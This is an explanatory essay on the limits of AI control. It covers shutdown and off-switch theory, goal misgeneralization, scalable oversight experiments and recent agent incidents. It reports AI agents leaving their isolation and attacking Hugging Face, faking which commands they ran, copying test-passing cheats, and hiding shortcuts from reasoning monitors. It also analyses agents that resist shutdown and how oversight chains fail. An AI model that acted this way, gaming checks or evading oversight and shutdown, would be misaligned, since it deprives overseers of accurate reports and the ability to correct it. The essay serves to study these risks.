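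The comparison with physics is also limited, because the laws of thermodynamics, which govern energy and heat, together rule out every perpetual motion machine, but no known law stops engineers from making the risk of failure smaller and smaller. *Designing for perpetual control*, an essay that develops Yampolskiy's comparison, acknowledges part of this difference. It notes that a motion machine loses energy to its surroundings and stops, while a learning machine keeps running but drifts away from what its designers intended. The essay also accepts that no machine will run for ever, and says that control resembles perpetual motion more closely the longer it has to last. It is therefore more useful to ask how much risk builds up over a given period.

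### How small risks add up

If the chance of a fatal loss of control is p every year, the chance that it happens within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, the chance is about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. For any constant p above zero, however small, the chance approaches 100% as n grows.

Failure is not certain if the yearly chance of it falls fast enough. Suppose the chance is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly chances add up to 2%, so the total risk can never exceed 2%. But if the chance falls more slowly, from 1% in the first year to a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, and failure is eventually certain.

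| Yearly chance of failure | Total over 100 years | Total over 1,000 years | Total over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 1%, then halving every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5.1% | 7.2% | 100% |

In the last of these cases, the total would not reach 50% for nearly 10^30 years, far longer than the age of the universe. A proof that control must fail eventually could therefore be correct but have no practical importance.

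The risk may fall over time for several reasons. *What is existential security?*, a commentary on the philosopher Toby Ord's work, points out that some protections continue to work in later periods, so a constant effort can keep reducing the risk. The supply of new man-made dangers may also be limited, for instance because technology reaches a ceiling. Another reason is that part of the risk comes from ignorance. Suppose a design has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would destroy us within a year, and is otherwise safe. If we survive the year, we know the flaw was not there, so the risk falls from 10% to zero.

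Yampolskiy would answer that a good record proves little about a machine that learns. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his main worry is a system that changes its mind after deployment, as an employee may find honesty less useful after becoming the boss. New systems and hostile people could also keep the risk from falling. In an exchange about *The discount rate is not zero*, one commenter thought that misaligned AIs built by bad actors could pose a 1–5% risk of extinction per century, even in a world with an aligned AI. If that rate never fell, extinction would become more likely than not after about 1,400 years at 5%, or 6,900 years at 1%.

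The yearly risk could plausibly stay constant if every year brings new systems, changes and attackers. It could also fall, if the machines stop changing in dangerous ways or if reliable AI systems help to check their successors. Halving every year seems too optimistic as a literal forecast, since the risk would fall to about one in a hundred million after twenty years. While developers are racing to build more capable systems, the yearly risk may well rise. It seems most likely to rise first and fall later, if people survive the rise. The total risk would then depend mainly on how high the yearly risk gets and how long it stays high.

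Yampolskiy doubts that AI systems could check their successors, because a verifier is also software that somebody must verify. He thinks people would already need a proven safe system that is at least as complex. That claim is too strong for mathematical proofs, since a small program can check a very long proof about a much larger program, as the busy beaver collaborators showed. He is more convincing when he says that nobody knows how to prove things about the physical world or the people in it.

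### Would machines remake the environment for themselves?

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from him and has spent years explaining it, think that the risk could not keep falling even if the first advanced AIs were friendly. Their argument concerns machinery that no longer depends on people and makes all its own replacement parts. It has roughly these steps:

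1. Parts wear out, so the machinery must keep producing new ones, and it also keeps learning new code.
2. Parts and code affect their surroundings in countless ways. Whatever happens to help its own survival and copying becomes more common, as in biological evolution.
3. Machines and people need different conditions. Making computer chips involves extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, and chips don't need oxygen or water as people do.
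4. A control system can detect and correct only a tiny fraction of these effects, while selection acts on all of them.
5. The environment therefore drifts towards what the machines need, until people can no longer live in it.

Ellen calls this *substrate-needs convergence*. It does not require any machine to want people dead, and it would be slower than in most AI disaster stories. Landry estimates it would take less than 500 years. Ellen also thinks nobody could soundly show that the long-term risk stays below any reasonable percentage, which is a stronger claim than Yampolskiy's point about guarantees.

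In a forum discussion, a critic accepted that the pressure was real but saw no proof that it could not be overcome. He noted that people teach infants to use the toilet, and that most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for many generations even though the meat would be useful. He suggested that an AI might likewise have an instinct against pollution, and that a society of AIs might have a culture that protects the Earth. Ellen answered that cows and people need much the same environment, that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, and that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal. The critic also suggested that machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that a population does not make decisions as a single agent, and that some machines would stay on Earth.

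In *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a commenter imagined that an aligned AI could design a successor with error correction good enough to keep its copies intact until the heat death of the universe. Ellen accused him of attributing a "magical quality" to error correction. Error correction can preserve a stored program, but a machine that learns also acquires new code, and even an exact copy of a program can have unforeseen effects on the world.

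The crux is the move from step 4 to step 5. To keep people alive, a controller has to keep the things they need, such as air, water and temperature, within tolerable limits. It can correct a harmful change without knowing which component caused it, so it does not have to track every effect of every component. Ellen replies that people depend on innumerable other conditions. That may be true, but he would have to show that some of them will escape correction. He cannot show this just by pointing out that selection acts on more effects than control does. The human body has the same problem, since selection favours cells that multiply without restraint. The body usually suppresses those cells for decades, though some people do die of cancer.

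The argument is most worrying for machinery that can change itself freely and no longer needs people. It is weaker if designers fix most of the code and hardware, because selection needs variations that get copied. The critic thought Ellen had at best an argument for *practical* impossibility. Ellen replied that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. He may be right, but a practical argument needs evidence about how fast the drift would be and how well machines could correct it, and neither side has much so far.

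### Two recent formal papers

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five "pillars of impossibility", including a proof that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. This means that a single counterexample can quickly show that a system is unsafe, but no known method can confirm the safety of every safe system in a reasonable time. Yao defends the focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable AI would seek out unusual situations and exploit them. That is a reason to worry about the worst inputs to a system, but the theorem is about the systems that are hardest to check, and developers can choose one that is easier.

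Yao also concludes that safe systems are almost infinitely rare. With four inputs, each either 0 or 1, there are 65,536 possible yes-or-no rules, and if only one is safe, a random choice will almost certainly miss it. But real tasks usually have many safe solutions, and training does not choose at random. For example, almost all possible settings of a language model produce gibberish, yet training routinely finds settings that produce good English.

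Yao goes further and claims that the safe systems have *measure zero*, meaning that a random sample would have no chance of including one. The proof outline shows that a small change can push a system across the boundary between safe and unsafe. This makes the boundary thin but not the safe region itself, just as a coastline has no area although the island inside it does. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random systems (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas a set of measure zero would have yielded none.

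The paper also assumes that society will tolerate at most one error in a billion operations. Yao calculates that even this error rate would lead to a catastrophe every 11.6 days at a thousand decisions a second, again treating every error as a catastrophe. Yao first calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible" but later says the results are "not a declaration of impossibility" and lists accepting some risk as one of three ways forward.

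In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) of NIST, the US standards agency, asks the narrower question of whether any set of guardrails can block every prompt that its owner considers unacceptable. He adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a checker could prove that no program shorter than a billion bits can print some forbidden prompt. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and print the prompt. That would contradict the proof, so for a large enough number of bits, there are true statements of this type that the checker cannot prove.

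Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy does not follow from his proof. The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that. For example, a filter that rejected every prompt would let nothing harmful through, and Chaitin's theorem would still hold. Vassilev's practical examples are more convincing than his theorem. A request to explain how people break the encryption used by banks could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and attackers can disguise what they want in many ways. He recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules, and notes that his proof does not show attackers how to evade a policy.

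### Certainty and acceptable risk

Nobody knows how to be certain that a superintelligence that keeps changing will stay under control forever. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that some colleagues find this obvious, since no software is completely safe. How much it matters depends on how much risk people are willing to take and for how long. If the risk of losing control were 0.1% a year, it would be about 1% over ten years and about 10% over a century. Yampolskiy agrees that confining an AI makes it safer and gives people more time, but he warns that a system might already be able to escape while its developers are testing it.

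He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, and would use narrow systems to cure diseases and solve other specific problems. He thinks this should be easy, because not building something takes no effort. But a permanent ban must never fail either. If each year there were a 0.1% chance that somebody would break the ban and build a machine that destroyed humanity, there would be the same 9.5% chance of disaster within a century. A ban might still be much safer than building the machine, but its supporters would have to compare the two risks to show this. A proof that neither risk can be zero does not help with that comparison.

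## Why might control be hard in practice, even if nothing rules it out?

The risk of losing control depends partly on how developers make AI systems. They train a modern system rather than write its behaviour line by line. They give it a huge number of tasks, score the results, and let an automatic procedure adjust its internal numbers until it scores well. In *reinforcement learning*, the score is a reward for the system's actions. Training can produce very capable systems, but even the engineers have little idea what goes on inside them, including what goal, if any, a system has learned.

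### Learning the wrong goal

A reward has to depend on something a computer can measure, which may differ from what the developers want. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded for seeing few dry plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and was rewarded for how high the top of the red brick was when it let go. It learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall.

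Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that played a video game called CoinRun and ignored the coin after researchers moved it. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else nothing, so the reward expressed the intended goal exactly, but the agent seems to have learned to go to the right-hand end of the level. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent still plays competently in new levels, but it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

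This kind of failure can be hard to spot because it can look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. An agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin could lie elsewhere, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

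More varied training can fix the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere. But the researchers knew what to vary because they already knew what had gone wrong. Another remedy is to let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found that this improved results in CoinRun, but agents that used their own internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. Their internal state did not seem to represent the coin, so they had little way to detect that it had moved.

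Thorstad doubts that such examples reveal much about advanced AI, because many of them involve very simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give every living person tumours to speed up its research, and gave the right moral reasons.

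This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean. It is weaker evidence about how they would act, because a system can know what its makers intended without pursuing it. Thorstad's argument about how bad the errors would be is stronger. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. He argues that no known case of misgeneralization is nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe.

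The errors are still difficult to predict. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict how agents will behave in unfamiliar environments from how they were trained. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 such environments. Developers usually train large models in several stages, but researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of stages shapes an agent's final behaviour.

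### Reasons to keep running

A wrong goal would matter less if people could always correct it, but an AI may have a reason to prevent correction even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Bostrom stated the general idea, called *instrumental convergence*, in 2012. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals.

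Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise this idea in 2021. They considered every way of assigning a set of values to the states an agent can reach, and asked how many of those assignments favour a given choice. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or keep running and settle in whichever of nine other states it values most. If we assign ten different values to the ten states at random, shutdown gets the highest value only one time in ten. The other nine times, a patient agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, showing that choices that keep more options open tend to be best. They conjectured that patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

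Thorstad thinks the argument proves much less than its proponents need. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI might likewise find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. To threaten humanity, it would have to consider it reasonable to permanently disempower everyone in pursuit of its goals. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

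His objection to the counting itself is especially good. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, Turner's theorem implies that most distributions of values favour going there. If agents behaved this way, developers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a clever agent would see that these states are much the same, we can't predict its choice by counting them.

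A later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár takes training into account. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of values that leads to the best behaviour in training. Thorstad replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that, on this assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would still be no more likely to leave an unattended albino snake alone than to steal it. Real systems generalize much better than that. Both theorems treat unfamiliar states as if training had no bearing on them, much as Yao treated training as a random choice of systems.

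Bostrom's basic observation still holds despite these criticisms. Staying switched on and having resources would help with most goals, and how dangerous this is depends on what else the AI cares about. An AI that has learned a strong regard for people may behave like Thorstad outside the bank. If its goal leaves people out, it has nothing to weigh against the advantages of power. A weak regard for people might not be enough either, if the AI values its other goals more than avoiding harm to people. Thorstad is right that nobody has proved this will happen, but his bank example is reassuring only if training gives AI systems something like his scruples.

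### The off-switch game

*Corrigibility* is an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues, who set out the problem in 2015, also wanted such a system not to deceive its programmers, to tend to repair its safety equipment if it broke, and to preserve people's ability to correct it as it developed. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) suggested that a machine might accept correction if it was unsure what people wanted, because a sensible person reaching for the off switch would be evidence that its plan was bad.

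In the off-switch game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it does not know how much a possible action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her decision. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
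- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad.

The robot therefore waits, and it has no reason to disable the switch.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, which simplifies to 6 − 10*e*. With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 5, so the robot should still wait. At 40%, it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. At 50%, when the human does no better than a coin toss, it is worth only 1, so the robot would do better to act at once.

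The robot's confidence matters just as much. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, only if the human is less likely to make a mistake than the robot.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Gain from waiting | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
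|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

As a robot becomes more certain of what a human wants, it learns less from her decision, so even a small risk of human error outweighs the benefit of asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that thinks it knows exactly what the human wants should defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is not perfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants, and recommends against building AI on models that do not account for uncertainty.

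A machine should sometimes ignore its passenger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. But a machine that is certain has the same incentive to bypass people whether it is right or wrong. A superintelligence would probably be very sure of many things that confused its overseers, so the incentive to defer might be weakest in the machines people most need to correct.

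The game also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the human. If it had learned to maximise the number of paperclips instead, it would learn nothing from her decision about whether its plan served that goal, and being switched off would only mean fewer paperclips. Uncertainty can help when an AI has the right aim but does not know the details, but it helps much less against goal misgeneralization.

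### Thornley's theorems and a way round them

Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems that suggest it is hard to build an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone even if it has learned the wrong goal. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. The theorems concern the agent's preferences, but an agent counts as having a preference if it acts as though it does, whatever goes on inside it.

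His starting point is that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to stop the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down will try to get it pressed. Most of the conditions are modest, such as the agent thinking at least one step ahead. Developers would therefore like an agent with no preference about when it shuts down.

Thornley's next theorem suggests that useful agents will seldom be like this. He imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It might have a short life or a long one, and might discover between zero and five facts in either. Among lives of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. Suppose it has no preference between a short life with three facts and a long life with two. Then it must prefer a long life with three facts to a short life with three, because the extra fact breaks the tie. So each short life can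 tie with at most one long life, which means that at most six of the 36 possible pairs can be ties and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

A useful agent must sometimes be patient, giving up a little now to gain more later. Thornley's last theorem shows that such an agent will also, in some cases, accept a loss now to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Making an agent more useful may therefore also make it harder to switch off.

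Thorstad thinks the theorems leave out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. His dog, for example, drops things it would rather eat when told to. An agent can also infer from an urgent shutdown request that people expect something terrible to happen if it continues, and this may change its mind. One of Thornley's six conditions requires the agent not to care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, but an agent that respected people's wishes would care once they had asked it to stop.

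This is a fair objection to treating the theorems as a forecast. But Thorstad's replies are strongest for an agent that cares about people, and Thornley wants a safeguard that still works if training fails to produce such an agent. He calls it a third line of defence, after full alignment and a trained aversion to resisting shutdown.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives are. In his ice cream example, you might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. The theorem about the fact-finding agent assumes that preferences can't follow this pattern.

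He applies this to an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now because it is busy resisting, but it has a 90% chance of surviving to make two later. Allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average, while resisting yields 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an ordinary paperclip maximiser resists.

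Thornley's agent compares allowing shutdown with resisting it separately for each length of life. If its life is short, it makes one paperclip by allowing shutdown and none by resisting. If its life is long, it makes three by allowing shutdown and two by resisting. Allowing shutdown is better either way, so the agent allows it. It ignores the fact that resisting makes a long life more likely, because it does not prefer long lives to short ones. The same reasoning works if the agent wants something other than paperclips, which is useful when developers may not know what goal they have trained into it.

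*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* tested two small language models. In training, the models earned less reward if they kept choosing to be shut down after the same length of time. They were then given multiple-choice questions in which they could give something up to influence when they would be shut down. The average probability that they did so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B. The share of questions on which this was the model's most likely answer fell from more than half to less than 1% in both models. These are encouraging results for a short course of training, but a model that fully satisfied Thornley's condition would never give anything up to delay shutdown, and answering written questions is much easier than leaving a real shutdown switch alone.

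The proposal also has theoretical limits. The proof covers only cases in which resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. In a comment published with the test results, a researcher who defends the proposal concedes that such an agent might still build other agents that resist shutdown, if this seemed useful enough no matter how long the agent itself would run. Thorstad points out that the agent is also less useful. In one simple game, an agent can press a button to gain three extra moves and collect more coins. Thornley's kind of agent presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the extra moves yielded a thousand times as many coins. People might accept this loss of usefulness in a very powerful system.

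*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches. It treats shutdown as part of a game like Hadfield-Menell's, and argues for agents that are uncertain about what people want, lack preferences between some options, and hold some aims that no amount of others can outweigh.

### Judging work that people cannot check

An off switch is useful only if somebody knows when to press it. A passenger can see that a car is about to hit a wall, but few people could tell whether a million lines of code contain a hidden flaw. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that people, or weaker AI systems, use to judge the work of a more capable AI.

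Poor judgement also affects training, because people's judgements often determine the reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label in training is correct, the agent may learn to give either the correct answer or the answer the engineer would give. Both earn the same reward unless something deceives the engineer, and that is when people most need the truth. This is the same problem as in the coin example, but it is harder to detect because people can't see the mistake by watching the screen, as they could when the agent ran past the coin.

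One proposed solution is *debate*, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The judge may be unable to check a million lines of code, but if one debater calls the code safe, the other can point to any line that isn't. Another proposed solution is a chain of overseers, in which people check an AI slightly more capable than themselves and, if they trust it, use it to check the next one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a version in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, which then help train still more capable ones.

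A third approach combines several imperfect overseers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having every overseer rate both the action an AI might take and a baseline action. The AI's penalty is the sum, across overseers, of the differences between the two ratings. No overseer needs to be as capable as the AI, but the method can catch a harmful action only if at least one overseer rates it differently from the baseline.

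All these methods depend on how much weaker the overseer is. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which weak language models judged strong ones successfully in some settings, but not when the gap became too large. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this effect. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini":

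- In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them.
- In Debate, a judge has to pick the right answer after hearing two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious flaw in a program and another looks for it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to prevent it.

The researchers measured capability with chess-style Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time. They fitted lines for how skill at each game rises with general capability, then calculated how well a chain of Guards could oversee a Houdini at the far end. Adding links narrows the capability gap at each link, but it also adds more links that can fail. The chain works only if every link does, so three links that each succeed 80% of the time give a chain that succeeds only 51% of the time.

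With a gap of 400 points and the best number of links, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fell further as the gap grew. Even the Debate result is poor, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues note that American nuclear reactors must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

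These figures are not estimates of the chance of controlling a superintelligence. The games are simple, the researchers told the models to be deceptive, and they calculated the success rates for chains from the fitted lines rather than measuring them. Links in a real chain might share blind spots, and advanced debaters might cooperate to fool the judge. In Wargames, more capable Houdinis hardly did better than less capable ones, so the low success rate may be due as much to the game's rules as to the gap in capability.

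The games also differed in how much capability helped each side, which could help developers choose better oversight methods. In one set of debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, capability helped attackers more than defenders, mainly because stronger models were better at writing flaws that worked, though no better at hiding them. Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight in which extra capability helps the overseer more than the system it watches. The results suggest that oversight is much easier when the capability gap between the two is small, so it matters how far each new system is ahead of the last one people had good reason to trust.

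### One attempt or many

Engineers usually make new machines safe by watching early ones fail and improving the design. MIRI's researchers doubt that this will work for superintelligence. Developers can practise on systems too weak to defeat people, but the first time they run one that is strong enough, they have to rely on what they have already learned. If their methods fail then, there may be nobody left to correct them. The practice may also mislead them. The coin agent behaved perfectly throughout training, and a cleverer system with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to defeat people.

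MIRI also expects AI to pass quickly through the human level, as it did in Go. That would leave little time to practise on systems nearly as capable as people. Modern transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting more chips, while a larger brain would take a long time to evolve.

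The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually, with people correcting problems along the way. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he argued that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, and that if an AI tried to manipulate people, their own AI assistants could block it like a spam filter. He also thinks new discoveries will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. Koçak and colleagues compared his arguments with Yampolskiy's and found that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

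Correction works for failures that people notice and survive. Researchers saw the agent run past the coin, changed the training levels, and solved the problem. Gradual progress would give developers more chances like this and keep the gap between overseer and AI smaller. But there would still be a first system that could take control if it tried. The previous system would be a good guide to how that one will behave if AI systems tend to fail in much the same way at every level of capability, but a poor guide if the failure is an attempt to take power that only makes sense once it can succeed. A less capable system might make a clumsy attempt earlier, which would warn people, but developers cannot count on that.

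## What do present AI systems show about control?

Today's AI systems are far from superintelligent, but many now work as agents, using computers for hours or days with little supervision. Some have bypassed their developers' restrictions. Others have followed the rules when they could have broken them. AI systems have also begun to help with safety research.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a software store they all used. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.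 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the hidden string for any task. They could have submitted it, because OpenAI's scoring did not check how they had obtained it. But they had read the research paper about the test and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. They then spent days looking for ways to fool this nonexistent check. Most of the agents that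 attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents cooperated to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something. In about 7% of the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. These were small and obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, says that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. One of the worst cases was a malicious software change with a misleading description.

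The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours still joined in, at least briefly. The moral reasons that GPT-4o gave reassured Thorstad, but an agent can evidently give the right reasons and act against them. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing an action's consequences from letting that knowledge affect the choice, and suggests that agents in recent incidents had the knowledge but did not act on it.

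OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It had noticed an earlier problem on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents crashed the software store, and its security staff began to investigate. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access, wiped the store and restarted on 7 July. By the next day agents were leaving each other messages again. The attack faded on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment. Investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

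The investigation left much unsettled. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the investigators could not run it themselves. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

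The 90% figure is also weak evidence about agents in general, because most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

### How cheating spreads

Experiments can separate the influence of other agents from an agent's own inclination to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. He told them not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, usually by writing code that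 returned the wrong answer the test required.

The figures below come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

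The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, cheating reached 12% when honest agents warned the others and 30% when they kept quiet. The spread depends heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the same networks. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

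Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of fault. Cheating spread in a less artificial setting at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents were working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent got false proofs past the checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick and copied it. They "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or complained, according to tbreak, a technology site, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

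These results matter for control because developers usually test one agent at a time. A model that cheats in 7% of cases when working alone may be tolerable, but the same model can cheat in nearly every case once it sees another agent cheat without consequences.

### What models write about their own behaviour

Developers can also look for cheating in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The Hugging Face investigators relied on such reasoning to work out the agents' motives. Training can make this evidence less reliable. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts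 that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

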